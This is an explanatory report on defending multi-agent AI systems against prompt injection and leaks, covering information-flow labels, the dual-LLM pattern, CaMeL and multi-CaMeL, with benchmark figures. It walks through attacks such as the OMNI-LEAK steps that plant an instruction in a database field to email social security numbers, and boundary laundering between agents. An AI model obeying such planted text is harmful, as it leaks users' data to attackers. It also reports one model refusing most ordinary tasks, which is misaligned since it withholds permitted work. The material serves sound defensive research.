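The fourth step amounts to choosing the message d that minimises R(d; H, Z), where R is the estimated risk, H is what the agent has already disclosed and Z is what everyone knows. The basic version of the protocol judges each message by its own contract. A stricter version uses H because individually harmless answers can together reveal private information. For example, a coordinator that asked about one Monday after another would eventually discover the pattern. This version limits both the risk each message may add and the total risk.

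When no message on the list is both sufficient and safe, the protocol can pass the private data to a trusted broker, which does the calculation and returns only an approved result or a failure code. Without a broker, the agent either sends nothing or asks the user for permission.

Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on each of three small models with seven or eight billion parameters. Five automated attackers then tried to guess the private facts, first from the final output alone and then with the internal records as well. Adding the internal records raised the best attacker's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points when agents shared freely and by 3.5 points under the basic protocol. Agents also completed more tasks under the basic protocol (56.7% compared with 37.3%), perhaps because small models cope better with short messages.

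Most of this privacy gain came from keeping messages short. A rule that allowed only brief, fixed receipts limited the attacker to the same 3.5 points, with 52.8% of tasks completed. The contract helped by limiting what agents could do with messages after delivery. In a test of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding a message or reading it after it had expired, agents succeeded 99.9% of the time when only the wording protected the data, compared with 0.4% under the protocol.

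Under stricter settings, the system completed fewer tasks. The version with a risk budget cut the attacker's gain to 2.6 points but completed only 47.3% of tasks. Adding the broker cut the gain to 1.7 points, but completion fell to 37.8%, often because the coordinator could not fit the broker's answer into its plan.

The broker was more useful in 400 harder cases, many of which required evidence from private data. Free sharing completed 86.5% of these tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. The basic protocol completed 68.4% and exposed information in 4.2%. With the budget and broker, completion was 80.4% and exposure was 1.6%.

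Ogundoyin and Ikram found much less reason to worry about inference. They looked for cases in which someone could work out a hidden value from messages that did not state it, and confirmed none in 179,098 checks. Both results can hold if inference depends on how specific the secret is. Someone's repeated absences may suggest a medical reason, for example, but will not reveal an account number. In that case, designers have more reason to worry about inference when a secret has only a few plausible values.

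The protocol's main practical limit is that developers have to write the possible messages, and the tests of whether they are sufficient, for each kind of exchange. This is manageable for meetings and refunds but much harder for open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance what a colleague will need. Models may also introduce errors when they write out a permitted message. In a test of 50 scenarios, agents that composed their own messages succeeded 64% of the time, and most failures came from formatting and copying errors. When ordinary software assembled the messages from the approved fields, all 50 succeeded.

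A minimal message can still be false, so a contract should also allow any field that software needs to check the message, such as the order number in the lamp customer's case.

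## What rules should govern what passes between channels?

A disclosure contract limits where a single message may go, but the retailer also needs rules for anything its agents copy, summarise or calculate from that message. Information-flow control provides these rules by labelling each piece of data and passing the label on to anything derived from it. Ordinary software checks the labels before a message or payment goes out, so the checks do not depend on a model recognising an attack.

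### Labels and how they combine

The method dates from Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. As Girrens and Wang explain in *SPA* (2026), each value has a security class, and information may flow from one class to another only if a fixed ordering of the classes allows it. The ordering forms a lattice, so for any two classes there is a least restrictive class that is at least as strict as both. Data derived from two sources receives that class, which gives it the protection both sources require without restricting it more than necessary.

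Two other models from the 1970s supply the rules. The Bell–LaPadula model protects confidentiality by forbidding sensitive data from flowing to destinations not authorized to receive it. The Biba model protects integrity by forbidding less trusted data from influencing anything that requires more trusted input. Often one model allows a flow that the other forbids. For example, an agent that copies a public web page into a secret payment file breaks no confidentiality rule, but it breaks the integrity rule if the payment system relies on that file.

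An agent system therefore needs a pair of labels for each item. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use a set of permitted readers and a mark of trusted or untrusted. When an agent derives something from several items, the result may go only to readers permitted for all of them, and it is untrusted if any of them is:

(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, untrusted if t₁ or t₂ is untrusted)

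If Ann and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. If a stranger wrote one of the files, the summary is untrusted.

Costa and colleagues then check two rules before each tool call:

1. Content may enter a channel only if everyone who reads that channel is a permitted reader of the content.
2. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and the inputs that matter are trusted.

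The first rule limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection. The second rule stops outsiders from steering important actions, but on its own it would let an agent send secrets to any destination named in a trusted request.

### The retailer's cases, label by label

In the retailer's system, "staff" can stand for the four agents and the people who operate them. The kettle customer's case then has these labels:

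| Item | Permitted readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message, with the false memo | Customer, staff | No |
| Her order record, with the £40 price | Customer, staff | Yes |
| The retailer's fraud-screening rules | Staff | Yes |
| The reply agent's summary of her message | Customer, staff | No |
| The orchestrator's decision, based on the summary and the fraud rules | Staff | No |

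The reply agent's summary no longer mentions that the customer was the only source for the £400 approval, but its label still records that an outsider influenced it. The orchestrator's decision inherits the label, so the second rule blocks the payment. The rule would also block it if the customer had only lied about the price, because the label depends on where the figure came from, not on whether the text contains a command.

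The designer must first label the customer's message as untrusted. Costa and colleagues, like Girrens and Wang, designed their systems for assistants that serve the person making the request, so those systems normally treat the user's request as trusted. The retailer's reply agent takes requests from strangers, so the same default would let the false memo through.

In the lamp customer's case, the orders agent looks up a stranger's parcel by mistake. The lamp customer's message is untrusted and may be read by the lamp customer and staff. The delivery record is trusted and may be read by the stranger and staff. A report that draws on both is untrusted and may go only to staff. The first rule stops the reply agent from sending this report to the lamp customer, which protects the stranger's address and keeps the wrong delivery status out of the answer. Restricting access to channels could not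 catch this mistake, but the record's label shows that it belongs to someone else.

The protection is incomplete. Unless the retailer counts entries in the shared record as consequential actions, the orchestrator may still write there that the lamp arrived, since only staff read that record. The refunds agent can then turn the customer down without calling any tool, so there is no call to block. If the orders agent had read the right customer's record but the record was out of date, every label would be correct and the false status would still be sent.

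### Noninterference and the two-run test

Engineers can also judge a system by how it behaves, using a standard called noninterference that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Under this standard, a system keeps a secret if changing the secret doesn't affect anything outsiders can observe. The integrity version requires that changing what outsiders write doesn't affect what the protected part of the system does.

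The retailer could test this by running its system once with the kettle customer's full message and once without the false memo, keeping everything else the same, and comparing what the refunds agent does. If the agent pays £400 in one run and £40 in the other, the memo influenced it.

Applied strictly, the standard would forbid the retailer from refunding anyone in response to a complaint, because the complaint is public input. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, notes that later programming-language research refined the idea by allowing flows that a designer explicitly permits. The retailer could permit the order number and the type of complaint to affect refunds. The test would then hold both constant and vary only the rest of the message.

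Two runs with identical messages may differ, because a language model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones. The tester therefore has to repeat each version many times and compare how often each action occurs. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a monitor for agents' tool calls, states the standard this way: if two situations differ only in a secret, no observer should be able to tell the outputs apart beyond a small margin, δ.

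Suppose the system pays £400 in 9 of 100 runs with the memo and in none of 100 runs without it. The memo almost certainly has an effect. If the system never pays £400 in either set, the memo might still work occasionally, because an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing in all 100 runs. A cleverer memo than the tester's might also succeed. The test can't detect accidental errors that are equally common with and without the memo, such as the orders agent's swapped digits.

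Few designers claim full noninterference for an agent. *PACE* uses it as a standard and acknowledges falling short. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would stop an agent that had read anything secret from calling almost any tool whose effects outsiders can see. They guarantee a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which covers the data an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from its choices. For example, if the retailer's agents contact the courier only about customers with a fraud warning, the courier can learn who has a warning even though no message mentions one.

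### How labels spread until they block useful work

The kettle customer is entitled to £40, but the second rule blocks that refund along with the £400 one. Once the orchestrator has read a summary of her message, its whole context is untrusted, because nobody can tell which parts of a context affect a model's next output. The rule then blocks even an operator's unrelated request to order more packing tape. Similarly, after the orchestrator has handled the kettle and lamp customers' cases in one context, only staff may read anything it writes, so it can't contribute to a reply to either customer.

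This is label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of it designers could avoid by arranging their agents differently. The researchers simulated how labels move through teams, without running any language models. In most of their experiments, each task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a sensitive label. An agent that received labelled material kept the label from then on, even if it only relayed the material. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it, since a strict policy might block these calls.

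The label affected the largest share of calls in teams with an orchestrator at the centre. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, that share was about 5 percentage points higher than in an ideal layout where agents communicated directly whenever one needed another's result. The excess was about 4 points in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring. A team in which every agent could contact every other did as well as the ideal, because no intermediary picked up labels from messages it was only passing on.

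This conflicts with the earlier finding that removing connections limits the spread of planted instructions. Twenty agents that can all contact each other have 190 links to monitor, compared with 20 if they all go through an orchestrator. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They also tested a less burdensome measure, giving the sensitive tools to a few agents instead of distributing them at random, and it reduced label spread in every layout they tried. Even the ideal layout left many calls under the label, so they conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove labels. The simulation shows how labels spread under these assumptions, but not how many real tasks would fail.

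### Keeping the planner's context clean

One remedy is to let an agent handle data without reading it. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, checks the label of each tool result before adding it to the context of the planner, the model that decides what to do next. If the result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, and the software fills in the contents when it calls that tool.

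Suppose an operator asks the orchestrator to send the day's complaints to the warehouse manager. The orchestrator can do this without reading them. The operator decided to send the message and chose the recipient, so both decisions are trusted, and the policy can allow an untrusted message body. An instruction planted in a complaint then cannot redirect the message, although the manager will still read the instruction.

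Hiding values doesn't help when the next step depends on what they contain, as it does with most complaints. FIDES can then use the dual-model pattern, in which a separate model without tools reads the variable and returns an answer in a fixed format. The label also records how much information that format can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a designer may decide to let it influence consequential actions while still barring free text from the same source. One bit is too small to contain a planted command, but the outsider may still control its value, for example by lying about whether a kettle arrived broken.

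Another remedy is to start a fresh context. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes monitors that remove certain tools when an agent reads untrusted content and restore them when a new session starts or a trusted input arrives. A designer can also confine the reading to a sub-agent. In Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova's *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent can read untrusted data in a context with its own label, and the calling agent cannot inspect the result without taking on that label.

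A fresh context is safe only if any untrusted data carried into it is labeled as untrusted. For example, the false approval in the retailer's shared record would survive a restart of the orchestrator, so the software has to store labels with the data.

### Releasing secrets and accepting outside data

Some tasks require exceptions to the rules. Declassification is the deliberate release of secret data to readers whom its label would exclude. For example, the retailer may want to tell the person waiting for a gift when it will be delivered, even though she isn't a permitted reader of the buyer's order. The retailer could write a rule that releases only the delivery date from the order.

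Such rules are hard to write in advance for less predictable requests. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) deliberately left declassification (removing the restriction from data altogether) out of Prudentia, an agent they built on FIDES. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each outgoing message instead.

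*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that automates more of the decision. It labels private records by whose they are and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When the decision depends on meaning, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output. This model never sees the conversation, so an outsider's messages do not reach it directly. In tests, 0% to 3.3% of protected items leaked, and the agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences. However, the release decision still depends partly on a model's judgment, and the study did not cover prompt injection.

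Endorsement is the corresponding exception for integrity, in which someone deliberately accepts outside data as trusted for a particular purpose. The retailer needs this for every refund. Its software could endorse the order number in the kettle customer's message after confirming that the order belongs to her account. It could also accept a complaint type from a fixed list and rely on the payment software's price check to cap the refund, while still treating the false memo as untrusted.

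In this arrangement, the retailer decides what to accept before any customer writes in. *Agenra* (2026), a language for specifying what agents may do, similarly has the application's developers classify the sources and control how approvals are issued. The agent can propose tool calls but cannot change the policy or approve anything itself. The guarantee depends on the developers classifying the sources correctly. *Agenra* points out that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text written by an attacker. The retailer's order database, for example, may contain delivery notes that customers typed in, so labeling the whole database as trusted would let planted text through. FIDES avoids this by allowing a separate label for each field.

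Verifying a document's origin is not enough to endorse it either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, argues that a digital signature can prove who wrote a document but not that its contents are safe or correct. Software documentation with a valid signature might justify a narrow exception, but only under a policy that someone with authority has set.

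When no policy fits, the system can ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential action. Endorsing the email lets the user approve it once instead of approving ten separate actions, but that approval would also cover an eleventh task slipped in by an attacker. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* includes the option of approving one exact call at a time. This is safer but interrupts people more often, and they may start accepting requests without reading them.

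Letting the planning model make endorsements is riskier. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a formal language for agent programs and proves that a plan without endorsements must comply with the policy, even if an attacker fully controls the model that wrote it. The proof assumes that developers have labelled sources correctly and put checks on all sensitive tools. A plan that endorses untrusted data can let that data pass those checks, which is how the two successful attacks in the tests worked. The model makes its endorsements before it sees any untrusted data, which reduces the risk. The language itself doesn't stop the model from endorsing too much, but developers can add limits.

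### What tracking achieves in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with malicious instructions planted in some of the data. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded, so hiding data in variables was not enough on its own.

Under the same strict policies, FIDES also completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic planner with simpler tracking when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Reasoning models may be better at working with variables whose contents they cannot see. Both of these systems are protected. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by as much as 30% compared with unprotected agents.

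Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because companies seldom let unprotected agents take consequential actions without human approval, so they counted how many approvals each system would need. Basic label tracking reduced the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Prudentia, which tells the planner about the labels and policies so it can avoid violations, reduced it by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. It also completed up to 9% more tasks when no approvals were available. The researchers ran these tests without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every policy violation in a successful run, so they measured convenience, not how well people spot malicious requests.

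SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, is stricter. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language with only six kinds of step, and never receives the tools' results. Software then checks the plan and rejects it if any flow would break the rules. Because the plan states every decision as an explicit condition, SPA can also track data that influences an action without being copied into it. If a plan pays a bill only when an email contains a certain word, the payment inherits the email's label even though it contains none of the email's text.

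SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves an invoice in which an attacker has inserted a bank account number. The next day, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The planner receives only a description of the saved invoice. When the plan retrieves the invoice itself, the untrusted label comes with it, and the check rejects the payment.

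| Test | Attacks that succeeded with tracking | Tasks completed without tracking | Tasks completed with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, where tasks extend over several requests | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

Tracking thus prevented SPA from completing more than two-fifths of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The main reason is that many legitimate tasks use outside data in important actions. For example, SPA would reject payment of an honest invoice because the invoice also comes from outside. Part of the loss may come from SPA's rule of rejecting a call if any input is less trusted than the tool requires, whereas FIDES can require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted message. However, Girrens and Wang's figures are not directly comparable with those for FIDES because the systems used different policies and set-ups.

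### Whether labels can follow a paraphrase

If an untrusted email is among a model's inputs, FIDES and SPA label the whole output untrusted, even if the model ignored the email, because they do not try to determine which inputs the model used. Rewording untrusted text therefore cannot remove its label, but labels also spread to outputs that the untrusted text did not affect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says the only safe assumption at present is that any input may have influenced the output, and calls more precise tracking an open problem. Its suggestions for research include measuring how much information an output carries about each input, and removing inputs to see whether the model acts differently.

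Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that software can already trace influence more precisely. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's records after the agent has finished. It first looks for outside text in the agent's later actions, using hidden markers, shared wording and similarity of meaning. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if the outside text had been replaced by something neutral. This resembles the two-run test, except that a model predicts the second run instead of the agent carrying it out. NeuroTaint also saves its findings with stored memories, so it can connect an action to text the agent read days earlier.

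Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios. In half of them, outside content influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 93.5% of these cases, and 92.1% of its alerts were correct. FIDES detected 54.0%, and 50.5% of its alerts were correct.

The comparison with FIDES is weak evidence about label tracking. FIDES is designed to block risky actions, not to establish whether particular content caused them, and the systems scored almost the same on two existing benchmarks that count unsafe actions. Also, 40 of the 92 cases FIDES missed came from four agent frameworks where it raised no alerts, possibly because of a problem with the set-up.

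Cai and colleagues also claim that FIDES cannot detect a poisoned search result that makes an agent call a different tool without copying any text. But under the rules that Costa and colleagues describe, a planner that has read the search result makes its next call in an untrusted context, so FIDES would block that call if the policy classes it as consequential. Cai and colleagues may therefore have tested a simpler version than the published design.

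NeuroTaint's errors show why precise tracing is difficult. Ten of its 13 misses involved text that agents had reworded repeatedly, stored and retrieved later, or otherwise changed until little similarity remained. Most of its 16 false alarms came from actions that merely concerned the same topic as the outside text, or that used facts the model already knew. All these results came from agents using GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the expected cases, probably in part because the stronger model more often ignored the planted content, which left less to find.

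*Causality Laundering* (2026), which proposes another monitor for tool calls, takes the opposite view from Cai and colleagues. It argues that fully tracking indirect influence is impractical because nobody can inspect a model's internal reasoning, and it claims to block only direct flows of secret data.

The two sides are partly discussing different uses. A tracer that misses one case in fifteen is a poor basis for deciding whether a payment may go ahead, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until the tracer misses it. It could still be very useful after an incident. The retailer might use strict labels to hold back the £400, then use a tracer like NeuroTaint to find which records and agents the false memo had already reached.

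## How can one agent pass data to another without passing on its instructions?

The retailer's refunds agent needs the order number from a customer's message, but not the false memo in the same message. A report in ordinary prose can pass on both. Designers can use labels to block the resulting payment. They can also try to keep outside text away from every model that decides what to do, so that a planted instruction never reaches a model that could act on it.

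### One model plans and another reads

The dual-model pattern that FIDES sometimes uses comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). Willison's version has three parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to call. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools, and designers should assume that an attacker may take it over. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores the results.

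Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The controller fetches the email but gives the privileged model only a variable name, as FIDES does. The privileged model outputs a request to summarize that variable, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary in a second variable. The privileged model then outputs a command to display the second variable. An instruction hidden in the email may spoil the summary, but the model that can send or delete emails never receives that instruction.

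This design works only if the privileged model never receives free text from the quarantined one. Willison allowed one exception, for answers that software can check against a fixed list of categories. He warned against feeding one model's output into another, because a planted instruction can make the first model copy that instruction into its output. Lee and Tiwari's relays reproduced planted instructions in this way the following year.

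Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also treats the user's input as trusted, so an attacker may still succeed by persuading the user to paste in hostile text.

### Turning the plan into a program

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness in the pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner never reads the notes, so nothing in them can change the plan. But the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and an attacker who can edit them can replace Bob's address with their own. The assistant then follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

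Their system, CaMeL, addresses this by turning the plan into a program, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The planner writes the program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. A custom interpreter runs it, tracks which values came from which others, and attaches tags, called capabilities, that show each value's source and who may read it. A policy might allow emails only to trusted recipients. The tag on Bob's supposed address shows that it came from the notes, so the interpreter can stop the email or ask the user to approve it.

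CaMeL offers two separate protections. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data cannot add actions to the plan made from trusted instructions, because the planner finishes its program before any tool returns data. The second is a policy check that protects the data passed to each tool, but someone must write and maintain the policies.

Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence that does not rely on more AI, but he worries about its policies because he finds such rules hard to get right, even after two decades in application security. The policy checks can also block useful work. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that turning them on halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

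### A planted database entry and three agents

CaMeL's designers built it for a single agent. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, studied a team without such protection, in which an orchestrator directs a database agent and a notification agent that sends emails. The database has a public table of employees and a private table with their social security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only when the person using the system is entitled to see it, so an attacker without that right gains nothing by asking. The attack instead waits for someone who has it:

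1. The attacker plants an instruction in the public table, in a text field meant for a department's name.
2. A privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in, and the database agent reads the planted entry.
3. The database agent obeys and retrieves the social security numbers, which this user's permissions allow.
4. It reports the numbers to the orchestrator and tells it to send them on.
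5. The orchestrator has the notification agent email them to the attacker.

Costello's attack on ServiceNow also used an administrator's permissions. In both cases the access control worked as designed, but it checked only whose session the request came from, not whether an attacker had instigated it.

Naik and colleagues ran the attack 3,000 times on each of five models from 2025, varying the planted text, the user's question and the size of the database. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in 4 to 9 runs, depending on the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them once in 9 to 20 runs, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked them only once in its 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Knowing the private table's name helped attackers only slightly.

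Claude Sonnet 4 was less resistant when it served as the orchestrator above sub-agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 runs. The database agent had paraphrased the planted instruction, and the orchestrator no longer detected it as an attack. A resistant orchestrator therefore does not make up for a weak sub-agent that reads outside text for it.

Naik and colleagues estimate that even an attack that succeeds once in 500 queries could leak a 100-person company's data within five days. This assumes that everyone has privileged access and asks one question a day, and that every question touches the planted entry. On those assumptions, the chance of at least one leak in five days is 63%.

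Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, rebuilt the same team with CaMeL inside each agent and GPT-5.2 as the underlying model. The attack failed in all five trials, and the system still answered every ordinary question correctly. Five trials are too few to establish much, since an attack that works a third of the time would fail five times in a row 13% of the time. The design gives a better reason for confidence, because the database agent's planner writes its query before the planted entry is read. The entry therefore cannot add a second query for the private table.

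### Why protecting each agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues then found a request for which the same protection fails. They again used an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL planner and interpreter. The user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of all job applicants' information on Slack. One entry in the applicant database contains an instruction to email the information to an outside address.

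The database agent's planner writes a one-step program that fetches the table. The orchestrator's planner writes three steps: get the applicants' records, have the quarantined model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. Neither planner reads any records, so both programs are the same whether or not the records contain the planted instruction.

The orchestrator's third step causes the problem by inserting the summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treats that message as its user's request, so its planner reads all of it, including the planted instruction. The planner then writes a two-step program that sends the summary to Julie and emails it to the attacker.

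This is boundary laundering, in which data that one agent treated as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction when passed to the next agent. No agent broke CaMeL's rules. The orchestrator's interpreter had a record of where the summary came from but sent only the text, so the notification agent's interpreter, which had no such record, treated the text as a genuine request. A policy based on tags would not have protected the notification agent, because the attacker's address now counted as part of that request.

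The two attacks ended differently because the user's requests were different. To steal the social security numbers, the attacker needed the database agent to open another table and the orchestrator to send an email, and neither step was in the plan. The job-applicant request already moved private data to an agent that could send emails, so the attacker only had to take over that last agent. Protecting each agent separately is therefore much weaker when the user's own request makes one agent pass outside text to another.

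### What the impossibility claim means

Peters-Gill and colleagues also argue that this weakness extends beyond their example. They consider teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent can call the agents below it and treats the agent that calls it as its user. They claim that if such a team has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, the team as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it.

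The proof assumes that agents can carry out two ordinary kinds of request: calling a tool and returning the result, and calling a tool and using the result in a call to another tool or agent. If an agent, A, has a tool that returns untrusted data, A must also have either a sub-agent or a caller, because the team has at least two agents.

- **A has a sub-agent, B.** Some request makes A call the tool and then send B an instruction based on the result. "Read the latest complaint and ask the refunds agent to deal with it" is such a request. B then makes its plan from untrusted data.
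- **A has a caller, C.** Some request makes C ask A for the tool's result and then call A again with an instruction based on that result. A now makes its second plan from data that it handled safely the first time.

In either case, untrusted data has shaped an agent's plan, which control-flow integrity forbids. The second case is easy to overlook. Even a sub-agent that only the orchestrator can contact may receive planted text as an instruction, because the orchestrator can send the sub-agent's own answer back to it.

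The claim establishes that at least one request is vulnerable, but not that all are. If an operator asks how many parcels the retailer sent on Tuesday, the orchestrator can get the number from the orders agent and show it to her. No agent receives an instruction built from that answer, so no plan depends on it. Even when a request is vulnerable, an attack may fail because the summary drops the planted text or the next planner ignores it. The claim might not apply to a team that accepts only a short list of fixed requests, because the proof assumes that users can ask for the dangerous combinations.

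### Separate fields for instructions and data

The proof works because one agent sends another a single piece of text, and the recipient treats all of it as a request. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a remedy, Multi-CaMeL, which divides the call into two fields. The message field holds trusted instructions, which the sub-agent's planner reads. The variables field holds named values derived from outside data, and the planner never sees their contents. The planner's program can fetch a value while running and pass it to a tool or to the quarantined model.

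One of their test tasks asks the system to look at the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send them feedback. One website contains an instruction to send a malicious link to someone else. The orchestrator's call to the agent that handles Slack looks like this in each design, slightly simplified:

| | CaMeL in each agent separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Message | `Send a direct message to Dora with the following content: {dora_feedback}` | `Send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content.` |
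| Variables | None | `recipient`: "Dora"; `content`: `dora_feedback` |
| What the Slack agent's planner reads | The instruction and everything in the feedback, including any planted text | Only the instruction |

Multi-CaMeL's interpreter tracks where every value came from and rejects any call whose message depends on a tool's output, even if that output is harmless. This check is needed because planners might misuse the fields by mistake, even when told how to use them. The interpreter also passes each value's tags to the next agent, so that policies can still apply to data that has passed through several agents.

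Under this rule, the top agent's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. The plan fixes the wording of every message the top agent may send, so each sub-agent also plans from trusted text, and so do any agents below it. In principle, an engineer could replace each call to a sub-agent with that sub-agent's program and get one large plan, to which outside data cannot add a step.

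As with FIDES, the retailer would have to treat the operator's standing order to handle complaints as the trusted request, rather than the kettle customer's message. Software would deliver each customer's message as a tool result. The refunds agent's planner would then read only an instruction to process the claim stored in a certain variable, so the memo could not add a payment to its plan.

However, control-flow integrity would not stop the retailer from overpaying. If the plan already includes a refund and takes the amount from the customer's text, the system still pays £400. The retailer would also need a policy on which amounts to trust, or the payment software's price check.

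### Attacks stopped

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo benchmark by dividing its tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model in each setting, without any data policies, so the tests measured only the protection of the plan. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No protection | CaMeL in each agent separately | Multi-CaMeL |
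|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately achieved almost all of the reduction. The remaining drop, from 0.2% to zero, comes from only about nine successful attacks in 4,745, all on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the count is weak evidence for comparing the two designs. But all of these attacks worked through boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL is built to prevent, so the case for the remaining drop depends more on how the design works than on the count.

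The benchmark probably understates the danger of boundary laundering. Its planted texts are fixed, and their goals come from AgentDojo, where they were written for single agents. An attacker who knew that each agent had its own protection would write text that survives a summary and is addressed to the next agent. Lee and Tiwari's success against marking shows how much such adaptation can help an attacker. If multi-CaMeL's interpreter enforces the split correctly, the wording of the planted text doesn't affect what a planner reads.

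Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero without any protection doesn't prove immunity either, because attackers in a large public competition had some success against every frontier model. Claude Fable 5's low attack success rate is also hard to interpret. The model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when no attack was present, and such refusals may have reduced the number of attacks that could succeed. The researchers suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks.

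### Tasks lost

The researchers measured the cost to ordinary work mainly on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialised sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They left out 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, for example because the data did not exist. A language model judged the other 112:

| Model | No protection | CaMeL in each agent separately | Multi-CaMeL |
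|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

On average, using CaMeL in each agent lowered scores by 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. Averaged across the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points with CaMeL in each agent and less than one further point with multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the restrictions affect more capable models less. The trend is uneven, though, since Claude Fable 5 lost about 20 points in total and GPT-5.5 only eight.

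Although the average for the second step is small, GPT-4.1 dropped by 16 points, which a gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite partly offset. The researchers note that the two designs' confidence intervals overlap for every model, but overlapping intervals do not show that two results are the same. With 112 tasks in each setting, chance is unlikely to explain a drop as large as GPT-4.1's.

The second step reduced task completion more on the adapted version of AgentDojo, by nearly nine points on average. GPT-5.5 completed 86.6% of tasks without protection, 73.2% with individual protection and 66.0% with multi-CaMeL, although no attack had succeeded against it even without protection. GPT-4.1 fell from 78.4% without protection to 24.7% with multi-CaMeL. Adding data policies would probably reduce completion further, since they lowered CaMeL's results on the banking tasks.

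Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to settle on a plan too early. An ordinary agent can call another tool when a result shows that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner foresaw the need. The researchers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes code to process results it will never see. They regard this as a modest, one-off job for each set of tools.

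Some tasks counted as completed may also be of little use. In a published run of the website task under multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator's planner wrote the feedback before any agent had opened the sites. The planner praised the clean design and informative content of Dora's page, which contained only a line introducing the page, her email address and the planted instruction. The attack failed and both messages were sent, but neither contained any real feedback.

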